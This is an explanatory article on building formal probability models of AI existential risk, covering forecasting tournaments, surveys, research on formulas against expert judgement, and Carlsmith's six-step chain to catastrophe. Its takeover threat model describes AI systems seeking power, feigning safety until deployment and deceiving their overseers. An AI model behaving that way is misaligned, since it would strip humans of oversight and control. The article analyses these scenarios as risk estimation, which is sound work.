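# Formal probability models for estimating the risk from advanced AI

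## The proposal to replace gut estimates with stated models

A formal probability model of AI risk, or risk model, is an explicit set of variables, numbers and links between the variables, from which a reader can compute the probability or size of a harm. The harm is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear engineers use such models to estimate the chance of a reactor accident, and epidemiologists use them to forecast outbreaks. Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are instead personal judgements, informally called "p(doom)", and the people who give them seldom show how they reached them. The proposal is therefore to replace these judgements with models, or at least to use models to constrain them.

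### Numbers that argument did not move

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was an unusually thorough attempt to estimate risks by judgement alone. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 169 people took part. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-run political and economic events. They went through four stages and refined their forecasts in teams, with prizes for good written reasons. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or cut the population below 5,000, by 2100. The median AI expert answered 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

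Estimates within each group varied considerably around the median. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay opposing the use of such figures in government, reports that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from about zero to 1%. An expert near the top of the first range and a superforecaster near the bottom of the second therefore still differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of trying to persuade each other.

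The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that "few minds were changed", although it had offered money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, and less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation on questions where they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everybody else was. Some participants instead blamed the format in comments under the announcement, where they described slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The remaining experts may therefore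 not have been typical.

Scoring did not settle who was right either. Nobody could be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so for the long-run questions the institute rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. The fifth who did this best were less worried than their peers, with median probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2100 of 0.24% among AI experts and 0.088% among superforecasters. But this included only five experts, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who talk to each other a lot. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute checked 38 short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than they did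 but much weaker evidence about whether it would kill anyone.

In their written rationales, teams argued about whether advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have the means and the motive to kill people, how suddenly it would appear, whether its goals would match human ones, and whether people would give it power. Sceptics focused on the logistics of killing everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and others doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down every remote village. Worried participants replied that a single careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. One team imagined an AI that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold.

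Almost nobody calculated their estimate of the risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* emphasizes this criticism, which seems fair, especially about what happens once powerful AI exists. Still, that list of disputed points is already a good part of a model. It has the steps but lacks a number for each step and a way to combine the numbers.

### Newer estimates, and the popularity of 10%

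Later surveys have produced higher numbers without much more agreement. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. The self-selected audience at that event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5% to a slightly altered question. AI Impacts sent out its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%. Only about one in ten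 of the invited researchers replied, and the sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts used to find researchers.

Other figures are hard to compare because they concern different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing special is done, and five of them more than 10% even with practical countermeasures. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, so these higher figures don't necessarily show greater alarm than the tournament's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March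 2026, with about 3 percentage points due to AI.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Asked about the same figure, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and added that 10% did not seem unreasonable, in an interview quoted in International Business Times's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

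*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give. This agreement doesn't confirm the estimate. The models presumably learned from heavily overlapping text, including many human guesses about this question, so they may only have picked up the same guesses.

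### From a bare number to a two-step model

All the figures so far are subjective probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1 that represent how strongly someone believes a claim, given what they know. Subjective probabilities don't require a record of past cases, so they can be used here, where there are none. A conditional probability is the probability of one event, assuming another has happened.

Suppose a forecaster, Ana, thinks there is a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply do any work a person can, will exist by 2070. If it does, she thinks there is a 5% chance that it will cause human extinction by 2100. The 5% is a conditional probability. If she believes AI could not cause extinction in any other way, her overall probability of extinction from AI by 2100 must be 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2%.

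Ben also says 2%, but he gives AGI by 2070 only a 10% chance and thinks extinction is 20% likely if it comes (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). A survey would record Ana and Ben as agreeing, even though she expects the technology and thinks people will probably cope with it, while he doubts that it is coming and is much more afraid of it. If both publish only the 2%, readers can't see the assumptions behind it and so can't argue with them, which is what critics mean when they call such estimates opaque.

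The tournament provides a real example of how splitting one estimate into two can show where people disagree. In a questionnaire afterwards, the organisers asked some participants to assume AGI by 2070 and then give the chance of extinction by 2100. Superforecasters' median went from 0.225% without the assumption to 1% with it, while AI experts' median went from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was nearly nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it. If the gap had been mainly about when AGI arrives, it should have mostly closed, so most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens afterwards. The evidence is thin, because only about two dozen AI experts answered and the follow-up question did not specify that AI had to be the cause.

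A formal model does the same splitting explicitly. It has four parts, and Ana's reasoning is roughly the smallest example with all four.

| Part | What it is | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The things that could turn out one way or another | Whether AGI exists by 2070; whether AI causes extinction by 2100 |
| Structure | Which events lead to which | AGI can lead to extinction; without AGI, AI cannot cause it |
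| Parameters | The numbers attached to the structure | 40% for AGI; 5% for extinction, given AGI |
| Rule of combination | The step from those numbers to the answer | Multiply: 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% |

Someone who disagrees with the 2% now has to say which row is wrong. Ben would change the parameters. A third person might object to the structure because weaker AI could also cause extinction, say through weapons. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% if AGI never comes. The structure then has two routes to extinction, the rule of combination becomes a sum, and the answer is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.001 = 2.06%. The objection is sound, but it is useful to know that it barely changes the answer here.

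A model can have all four parts on paper even if its inputs were chosen to fit the answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* writes p(doom) as a formula with four probabilities, then fills it with "rough numerical guesses" chosen to be consistent with totals that well-known people had already announced. This is fine as an illustration of what those people might believe, but the formula cannot support totals that were used to choose its inputs.

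### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the best-known demand for a model on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023. He argued that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, according to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum thread, quotes him as saying that he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, and that after some 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He contrasted this with COVID and climate change, which have many models that people can examine, judge for themselves and see tested against data.

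Cowen asked for stated assumptions and a test against data. Anyone with a p(doom) could state their assumptions quickly. Testing is harder because the event has never happened, so researchers can test at most the parts of a model.

Several people answered that Cowen had overlooked existing work. One commenter in the thread pointed to a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of successive steps to catastrophe, but doubted that Cowen would like it. Other models covered parts of the problem. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain, and the research group Epoch had its own method, the "direct approach". Both address when powerful AI might arrive, but not the chance that people lose control of it, which a sceptic like Cowen could reasonably say was the part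 he had asked about. Another commenter built a small simulation in which alignment (roughly, how well an AI's aims fit human ones) first rises, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds humans' ability to oversee it. By the commenter's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

Another reply to Cowen was that he had asked for the wrong kind of model. Nobody has a mathematical model of whether the United States and China will go to war over Taiwan, and governments instead run war games and consult experts. Even the COVID models that Cowen held up as an example used equations for the spread of the virus but much looser methods for how the public would behave. On this view, a fair model of AI catastrophe would use explicit technical models for the technical steps and structured expert judgement for the political ones. That seems right, but it leaves much of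 the estimate to judgement, because much of the risk probably comes from the political steps, such as whether a company deploys a system it has doubts about or whether a government steps in. Each judgement would be labelled, though, and would cover a smaller question than a gut estimate of the overall risk.

Some critics wanted no model at all. One commenter thought that any mathematics at this stage would be "pretense of knowledge", since nobody knows which technical paths lead to AGI or what such a system would want. Another critic imagined someone asking, ten million years ago, for a data-tested model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees might pose to ground sloths. No trend line would have helped, and the useful thoughts would all have been speculative stories about things like weapons. The example is an argument against requiring data before taking a danger seriously, but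 not against asking for stated assumptions, because a speculative story also has assumptions that its author can write down.

### What a model is supposed to deliver

Advocates claim several separate benefits for risk models, and a model could easily deliver one of them and fail at another.

Proponents expect less bias because they think mood and group loyalty influence people less when they judge one narrow step at a time than when they answer a single enormous question. They also expect disagreements to become visible, as with Ana and Ben. The builders of one software model of AI risk cite a long dispute over disused oil platforms off Santa Barbara. By their account, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a single plan after a shared model focused the discussion on specific assumptions.

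A third claim is that new evidence can change the estimate for the variable it bears on without changing the others. Suppose a run of impressive AI systems persuades both Ana and Ben that AGI by 2070 is 80% likely. Her estimate of the risk of extinction rises from 2% to 4%, and his from 2% to 16%. Although they would have given the same answer in a survey, the same news should change their estimates by very different amounts.

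Finally, a model should let people compare safeguards before adopting them. On Ana's numbers, a safety technique that halves the danger from AGI lowers her figure to 1%, while a slowdown that cuts the chance of AGI by 2070 from 40% to 30% lowers it only to 1.5%.

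## Whether formulas reduce bias in judgement

Advocates of risk models expect less bias partly because of a finding in psychology. Since the 1950s psychologists have compared two ways of turning the same information into a prediction. In "clinical" prediction a person judges the information as a whole, while in "statistical" prediction a fixed formula combines it. The terms come from clinical psychology, but the research also covered predictions by university admissions staff and bank loan officers. The formulas were usually more accurate. It is much less clear that this result applies to estimating the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

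### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and concluded that formulas predicted better than supposed experts. Twenty-five years later, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes wrote that he could find no study in which experts had done better than a formula using the same inputs. William Grove and colleagues compared the two more systematically in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). They pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The rest showed little difference, so the advantage is dependable but not huge.

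Even a measured difference between formulas and judgement can be hard to interpret. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), which compared diagnostic formulas with doctors' judgement, attributes the differences mainly to the threshold each method uses to classify a patient as ill. A method that classifies more people as ill will miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms, but it isn't necessarily better at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones.

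More surprisingly, Dawes found that the formulas could be very crude. In one case, faculty at the University of Oregon rated psychology graduate students some time after admission. The admissions committee's scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with these later ratings (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). Only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee scores. A formula using test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38, with weights calculated from half the students and tested on the others. Putting the three inputs on a common scale and adding them reached 0.48.

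Dawes and a colleague then chose the weights at random. They fixed only the direction of each input, so that higher test scores always counted in a student's favour, and drew 10,000 sets of weights for each dataset. They also built a formula to imitate each human judge, using the weights that best reproduced that person's predictions. Four of their comparisons are below.

| What they predicted | Human judges | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past outcomes |
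|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In the neurosis study, 26 of 29 clinical psychologists did worse than a formula copied from their own judgements. The usual explanation is that the formula applies the same weights every time, whereas a psychologist may judge the same test profile differently on different days, because of tiredness or the patient who came before.

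The exact weights matter little, as long as they have the right sign. If X and Y are two unrelated inputs on the same scale, the score X + 2Y has a correlation of 0.80 with the score 2X + Y. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look at but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

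Much of this improvement comes from reducing noise rather than bias. Noise is scatter from one judgement to the next, while bias is consistent error in one direction. Fixed weights remove noise, and they stop a judge from changing the weights to favour a particular applicant. But a formula modelled on the judgements of someone who always guesses too high will also produce estimates that are too high, and more consistently.

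These studies measured success by correlation, which would not have revealed such an error anyway. Doubling every predicted grade leaves the correlation with the real grades unchanged. Dawes defended the measure by arguing that most social decisions involve picking the best from a set of options, such as the strongest applicants, and that only the ranking matters for this. An estimate of p(doom), however, needs to get the overall level right. His evidence therefore gives more support to using a crude formula to rank safeguards, or AI projects by how dangerous they look, than to using one to decide whether p(doom) is 2% or 20%.

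### Which conditions hold for AI

The studies had many similar cases, known outcomes and measurable inputs. According to Dawes, calculated weights do better than equal ones only when there are about 15 or 20 past cases for every input. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI. Some inputs, such as spending on computing, are measurable, but nobody can yet measure how a future system will behave when it has the chance to seize power.

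The best argument for extending the finding to AI risk is probably that equal weights need no past cases, and that Dawes recommended them for outcomes that nobody can observe in time, such as a student's eventual "professional self-actualization". He admitted he couldn't define this precisely, but he was fairly sure that intelligence, past achievement and a talent for impressing colleagues would all contribute to it, so he thought it reasonable to add up measures of the three.

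The kind of formula that did better than human judges in Meehl's and Dawes's comparisons needs the direction of each input's effect to be known and to stay the same whatever the other inputs are. Better test scores, for example, are a good sign whether a student's grades are high or low. In AI, informed people disagree about the direction of some obvious inputs. Letting anyone download and run a powerful model could raise the risk by arming criminals, or lower it by preventing one company from getting too much power. Greater capability makes an AI more dangerous if its aims conflict with people's, but perhaps safer if it shares their aims and helps to defend them. A risk model can represent this by using different conditional probabilities for the two cases, but it is then no longer the kind of formula that Meehl and Dawes tested.

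Some critics thought that better experts or longer time horizons would have reversed Dawes's results. He also had a good reply to them, which was that they had had 25 years to produce an example. Someone building an AI risk model can't give that reply, because neither side can point to a successful prediction of whether AI will kill everyone.

Some smaller questions in a model, such as whether AI systems will pass a given test by next year, resemble the ones in the studies. People can get better at judging such questions without a formula. *Developing expert political judgment* reports that less than an hour of training in avoiding common errors improved forecasters' accuracy by 6% to 11% in tournaments on world politics. However, those forecasters could check their forecasts against outcomes, which isn't possible with forecasts of extinction.

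### When splitting a question helps

AI risk models also differ from admissions formulas in that they mostly break one question into several. Psychologists have studied this separately, with mixed results.

In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Splitting improved accuracy for extreme quantities that people were very unsure of, but often made estimates of more ordinary quantities worse. Presumably it helps when people know more about the parts than about the whole. For example, someone who doesn't know how many nappies a country uses in a year may have a decent idea of how many babies it has and how often they need changing. The probability of extinction from AI is extreme and uncertain, so splitting it might help, but it's not obvious that anyone knows more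 about its parts. Whether the AI's goals will match human ones is a narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone, but it isn't much easier to answer.

Splitting a question can also help by sending each part to the people who can answer it. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected that these caused terrible injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. As Dawes tells it, the researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The answer was to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and protect bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points alone. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped people better than the existing one and was less likely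 to cause serious injury, and the city council adopted it. An AI risk model could divide the work similarly, with engineers judging whether a safeguard works and political experts judging whether a government would require it. However, these experts may have to judge things that don't exist yet, whereas the ballistics experts could rate real bullets.

The way a question is split can change the answer. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people what share of deaths in the United States have natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. Splitting unnatural causes also raised the estimate, from 32% to 53%, although the true figure was about 8%. Listing the components of an event makes people think of possibilities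 they had overlooked and give each one some probability, so the total rises even if it was already too high.

Someone who asks separately about extinction through engineered disease, war, the loss of farmland and "anything else" will therefore probably get a higher total than someone who asks a single question. A sceptic could lower the estimate in the same way, by listing the ways humanity might survive.

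People may make the opposite mistake when they receive the probabilities of the parts and have to judge the whole themselves. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reports that in earlier experiments, people thought an outcome less likely once they learned the probability of each pathway to it. Ten mutually exclusive pathways of 5% each add up to 50%, but a reader may notice only that the numbers are small. When Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data, they found that a small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect, so most readers may not make this mistake. The effect is still a decent reason to have the model add up the probabilities instead of leaving that to readers.

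Splitting a question into parts fails badly when the parts depend on each other and the forecaster treats them as separate. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, gives the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that his figure had been far too low. In titotal's view, the likely mistake was to ignore the connection between the stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strengths that will help him in the later ones. The same formula gives 26% if the chance per stage is 80%, so Silver's estimate depended almost entirely on his choice of 50%, even though splitting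 the question made it look carefully reasoned.

### Two per cent or one in thirty million

All of these models need numbers from people, and those numbers can depend greatly on how someone asks for them. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Williams, writing with the institute, describes them as largely from the UK and the US. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The tournament's experts gave broadly similar answers of 6% and 3%.

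The institute then showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It asked them to give their estimates by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and for AI to 1 in 30 million. The estimate for AI had been 2%, or 1 in 50, so it fell by a factor of 600,000.

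titotal blames anchoring, the tendency of uncertain people to stay near whatever number they have just seen. In a well-known experiment people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a wheel of fortune had stopped at a high number. Here the lightning and the presidency may have pulled the answers down, but it is also possible that the request for a percentage had pulled them up, because the percentages people meet in daily life are mostly between 1 and 100. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since it changed the format and added the examples at the same time. It doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth either, only that at least one of them is wrong by a factor of several hundred.

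An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect could be thousands of times smaller and still matter. Because the model multiplies its inputs, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. If a different format had lowered Ana's 5% estimate for extinction, given AGI, by a factor of only 100, her overall answer would have fallen from 2% to 0.02%.

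Splitting an outcome into steps might give some protection here, because people are used to thinking about chances like 40%, and multiplying several of them can produce a small probability that nobody had to estimate directly. This is a guess, since the experiment asked only about whole outcomes such as extinction. Comparisons between risks may also depend less on the question format than the individual estimates do. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second, even though both medians fell sharply. This is weak evidence, because a ratio of two medians is a rough measure. The institute later included better ways of asking about low probabilities in the research topics it listed in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

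### How a forum author got from 37.5% to 3.38%

A model's builder can reintroduce bias at every stage. One forum author built most of his model in public. In June 2025 he debated Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates, who puts the probability of doom at about 50%. Shapira had listed eleven claims, including that AGI isn't coming soon and that a superintelligent AI would spare humanity even if its goals differed from ours. He argued that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. The author assigned probabilities to the claims, combined them in a flowchart, and got about 37.5%.

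So his variables came from someone with a strong view on the answer, who had designed the list to test the excuses for not worrying. A sceptic would have started from a different list. The author also edited the list he used, merging one claim into another and splitting the claim that AI won't try to conquer the universe into three, with probabilities of 2%, 40% and 8%, for a total 50% chance of escaping doom at that step. It's hard to know whether he would have said 50% if he had left the claim whole.

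He admitted that his inputs were the usual gut estimates. He based his 80% chance that things go well once people can control superintelligent AI only on "vibes". titotal describes one way such inputs go wrong. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. This kind of modesty inflates estimates of rare events, and a model with many such inputs can repeat the error many times.

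Then came the adjustment. The author thought 37.5% was far too high, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters saw little risk, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unconcerned:

0.375 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0338, or 3.38%.

These three numbers cut his estimate by 91%, more than any of his judgements about AI could easily have done. In another version of the post, with slightly different figures, he wrote that before he started he had believed the answer was between 1% and 5%. He insisted that he hadn't set out to confirm this, and there is no reason to doubt him. But it also seems likely, as one reader suspected, that he would have picked other factors if the flowchart had given a different result.

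He also made an arithmetic mistake. He called his three numbers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one claim over another, and it multiplies the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.6. Multiplying these odds by all three factors gives 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. This calculation still treats the three pieces of evidence as independent, although superforecasters presumably also know that earlier predictions of doom failed.

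The figure proved easy to move. When the author later went through the factors on Doom Debates, he revised them and his probability rose to 8%, about 25 minutes after the discussion of them had begun, according to the timestamps that Shapira published. A year after the first post he reported 17.42%. His flowchart now gave 42.22%, only a little more than before. He had dropped two of the factors and replaced the third with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% to his own model:

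0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

With the old factors, the new flowchart would have given 3.8%. Changes in his beliefs about AI therefore explain less than half a percentage point of the 14-point rise, and the change in adjustment explains the rest, as he more or less acknowledged. He also called the 60% weight largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given 9.1%. Keeping the 60% but averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common way to combine forecasts, would have given 4.9%. The superforecasters' 0.88% was for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which differs from doom in his flowchart.

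Adjusting a model isn't always a mistake. The superforecasters' record is real evidence, and the forum author's flowchart had no place for it. He could have guarded against choosing the answer himself by fixing the adjustment before he saw the flowchart's result. Still, experience with older formulas suggests people shouldn't overrule them too freely. Dawes knew of a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had ever found a clinician who did better. The staff could have compared the formula's record with their own. The forum author had no record for his flowchart, so when its result of 37.5% struck him as absurd, he couldn't tell whether the model or his intuition was wrong.

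## Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

The simplest structure for a risk model is a chain, in which catastrophe happens only if every one of several events happens. The rule of combination is multiplication, and each number after the first must be a conditional probability. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Ana's estimate of 2% was a chain of two steps. The best-known chain for AI, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), has six. Each step is a claim about the world before 2070, with a probability that assumes the earlier claims are true.

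### Six premises and their product

The claims concern AI systems with three properties. These systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

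| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power like this and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
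| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises.

The first number came from his forecast of AI progress. The second came from his belief that planning would help with many tasks people want done, although collections of narrow systems might do them instead. He found the third much harder to estimate. He thought it would be very difficult to give an AI exactly the right goals, but he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems, and fear of lawsuits to keep companies from deploying systems they had doubts about. An AI might pretend to be safe until someone deployed it, but only some systems would have a reason to, and developers would be looking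 out for it. For the fourth, he expected smaller failures to provide warnings, but he also expected some developers to be reckless and others to feel pressure to keep up. He gave no more than 40% to the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the end of human power, because a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no reasons and no new numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about, although showing this was one of the model's main purposes. Modest changes would have been enough. Raising the first five numbers to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would have made the product 10.4%.

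The result of a chain is sensitive to the probability given to each step because errors in the same direction multiply. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 60% give less than 5%. Most people would struggle to say whether they believe something about 2070 with 80% or 90% confidence, but here that difference doubles the answer. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

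The chain makes it easy to use new evidence. In a later forum discussion, one commenter had trouble imagining any definition of "strong incentives" that AI developers' spending hadn't already met. Another gave the second premise only 90% to 95%, because some other kind of AI might prove more useful by the time APS systems become possible. A reader who now considers the first two premises certain and accepts the other four numbers gets an overall probability of 9.9%.

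### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, asked others to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviews are public, with overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. The table shows estimates from five of the reviewers and the superforecasters' medians.

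| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

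The lowest answer came from the philosopher Thorstad, who gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. The usual case for expecting AI to seek power relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all want it. Thorstad has since argued, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that the case needs a strong version of this idea, and that none of its leading defenders has established one.

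His numbers multiply to a result about two million times lower than Kokotajlo's. Yet the two men nearly agreed about when the technology would arrive (75% and 77%), and both gave the last premise 98%. Their differences on the third and fifth premises alone account for a factor of about 140,000. In this case the model showed where to look for the disagreement, as its advocates had promised, but did nothing to settle it.

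A software version of the model gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%. This figure seems to come from multiplying the median answers to the six premises, which gives roughly 9%. The median of the twelve overall answers is much lower, between 2% and 3.5%. The two differ because the sceptics doubted different premises. David Wallace gave the first premise only 10%, Garfinkel gave the third 15%, and an anonymous software engineer gave the fourth 10%. One very low number makes a reviewer's overall answer small but barely affects the median for that premise. The 9% therefore describes a composite reviewer, and it is close to Nanda's overall answer but to hardly anyone else's. The superforecasters' figures differ in the opposite direction. Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall answer was 1%.

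Some reviewers didn't accept the six steps as given. An anonymous academic gave no number for the third premise, and Wallace gave none for the sixth. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replaced the chain with a shorter one. He gave 85% to the first premise, 95% to something like the third, and 95% to an existential catastrophe after that, which multiplies to 77%. Kokotajlo filled in all six numbers, which multiply to 44%, but gave 65% as his overall answer because he thought long chains produce answers that are too low.

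### Why a long chain may give too low an answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith identifies three ways it could affect his own estimate: people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, they may avoid assigning very high probabilities, and catastrophe may happen in a way the chain of premises doesn't cover.

Nate Silver's 2% for Donald Trump's nomination is the standard example of the first. A small calculation shows how such an estimate can go wrong even if 50% is a fair figure for any one of the six stages. Suppose half of early front-runners are strong candidates, with a 90% chance at every stage, and half are passing fads with a 10% chance. A candidate picked at random then has a 50% chance at the first stage. But anyone who survives it is probably one of the strong ones, so the chance rises to 82% at the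 second stage and 89% at the third. The chance of surviving all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.27, or 27%.

Using 50% throughout, as Silver did, treats a candidate who has won five stages as no stronger than one who has won none.

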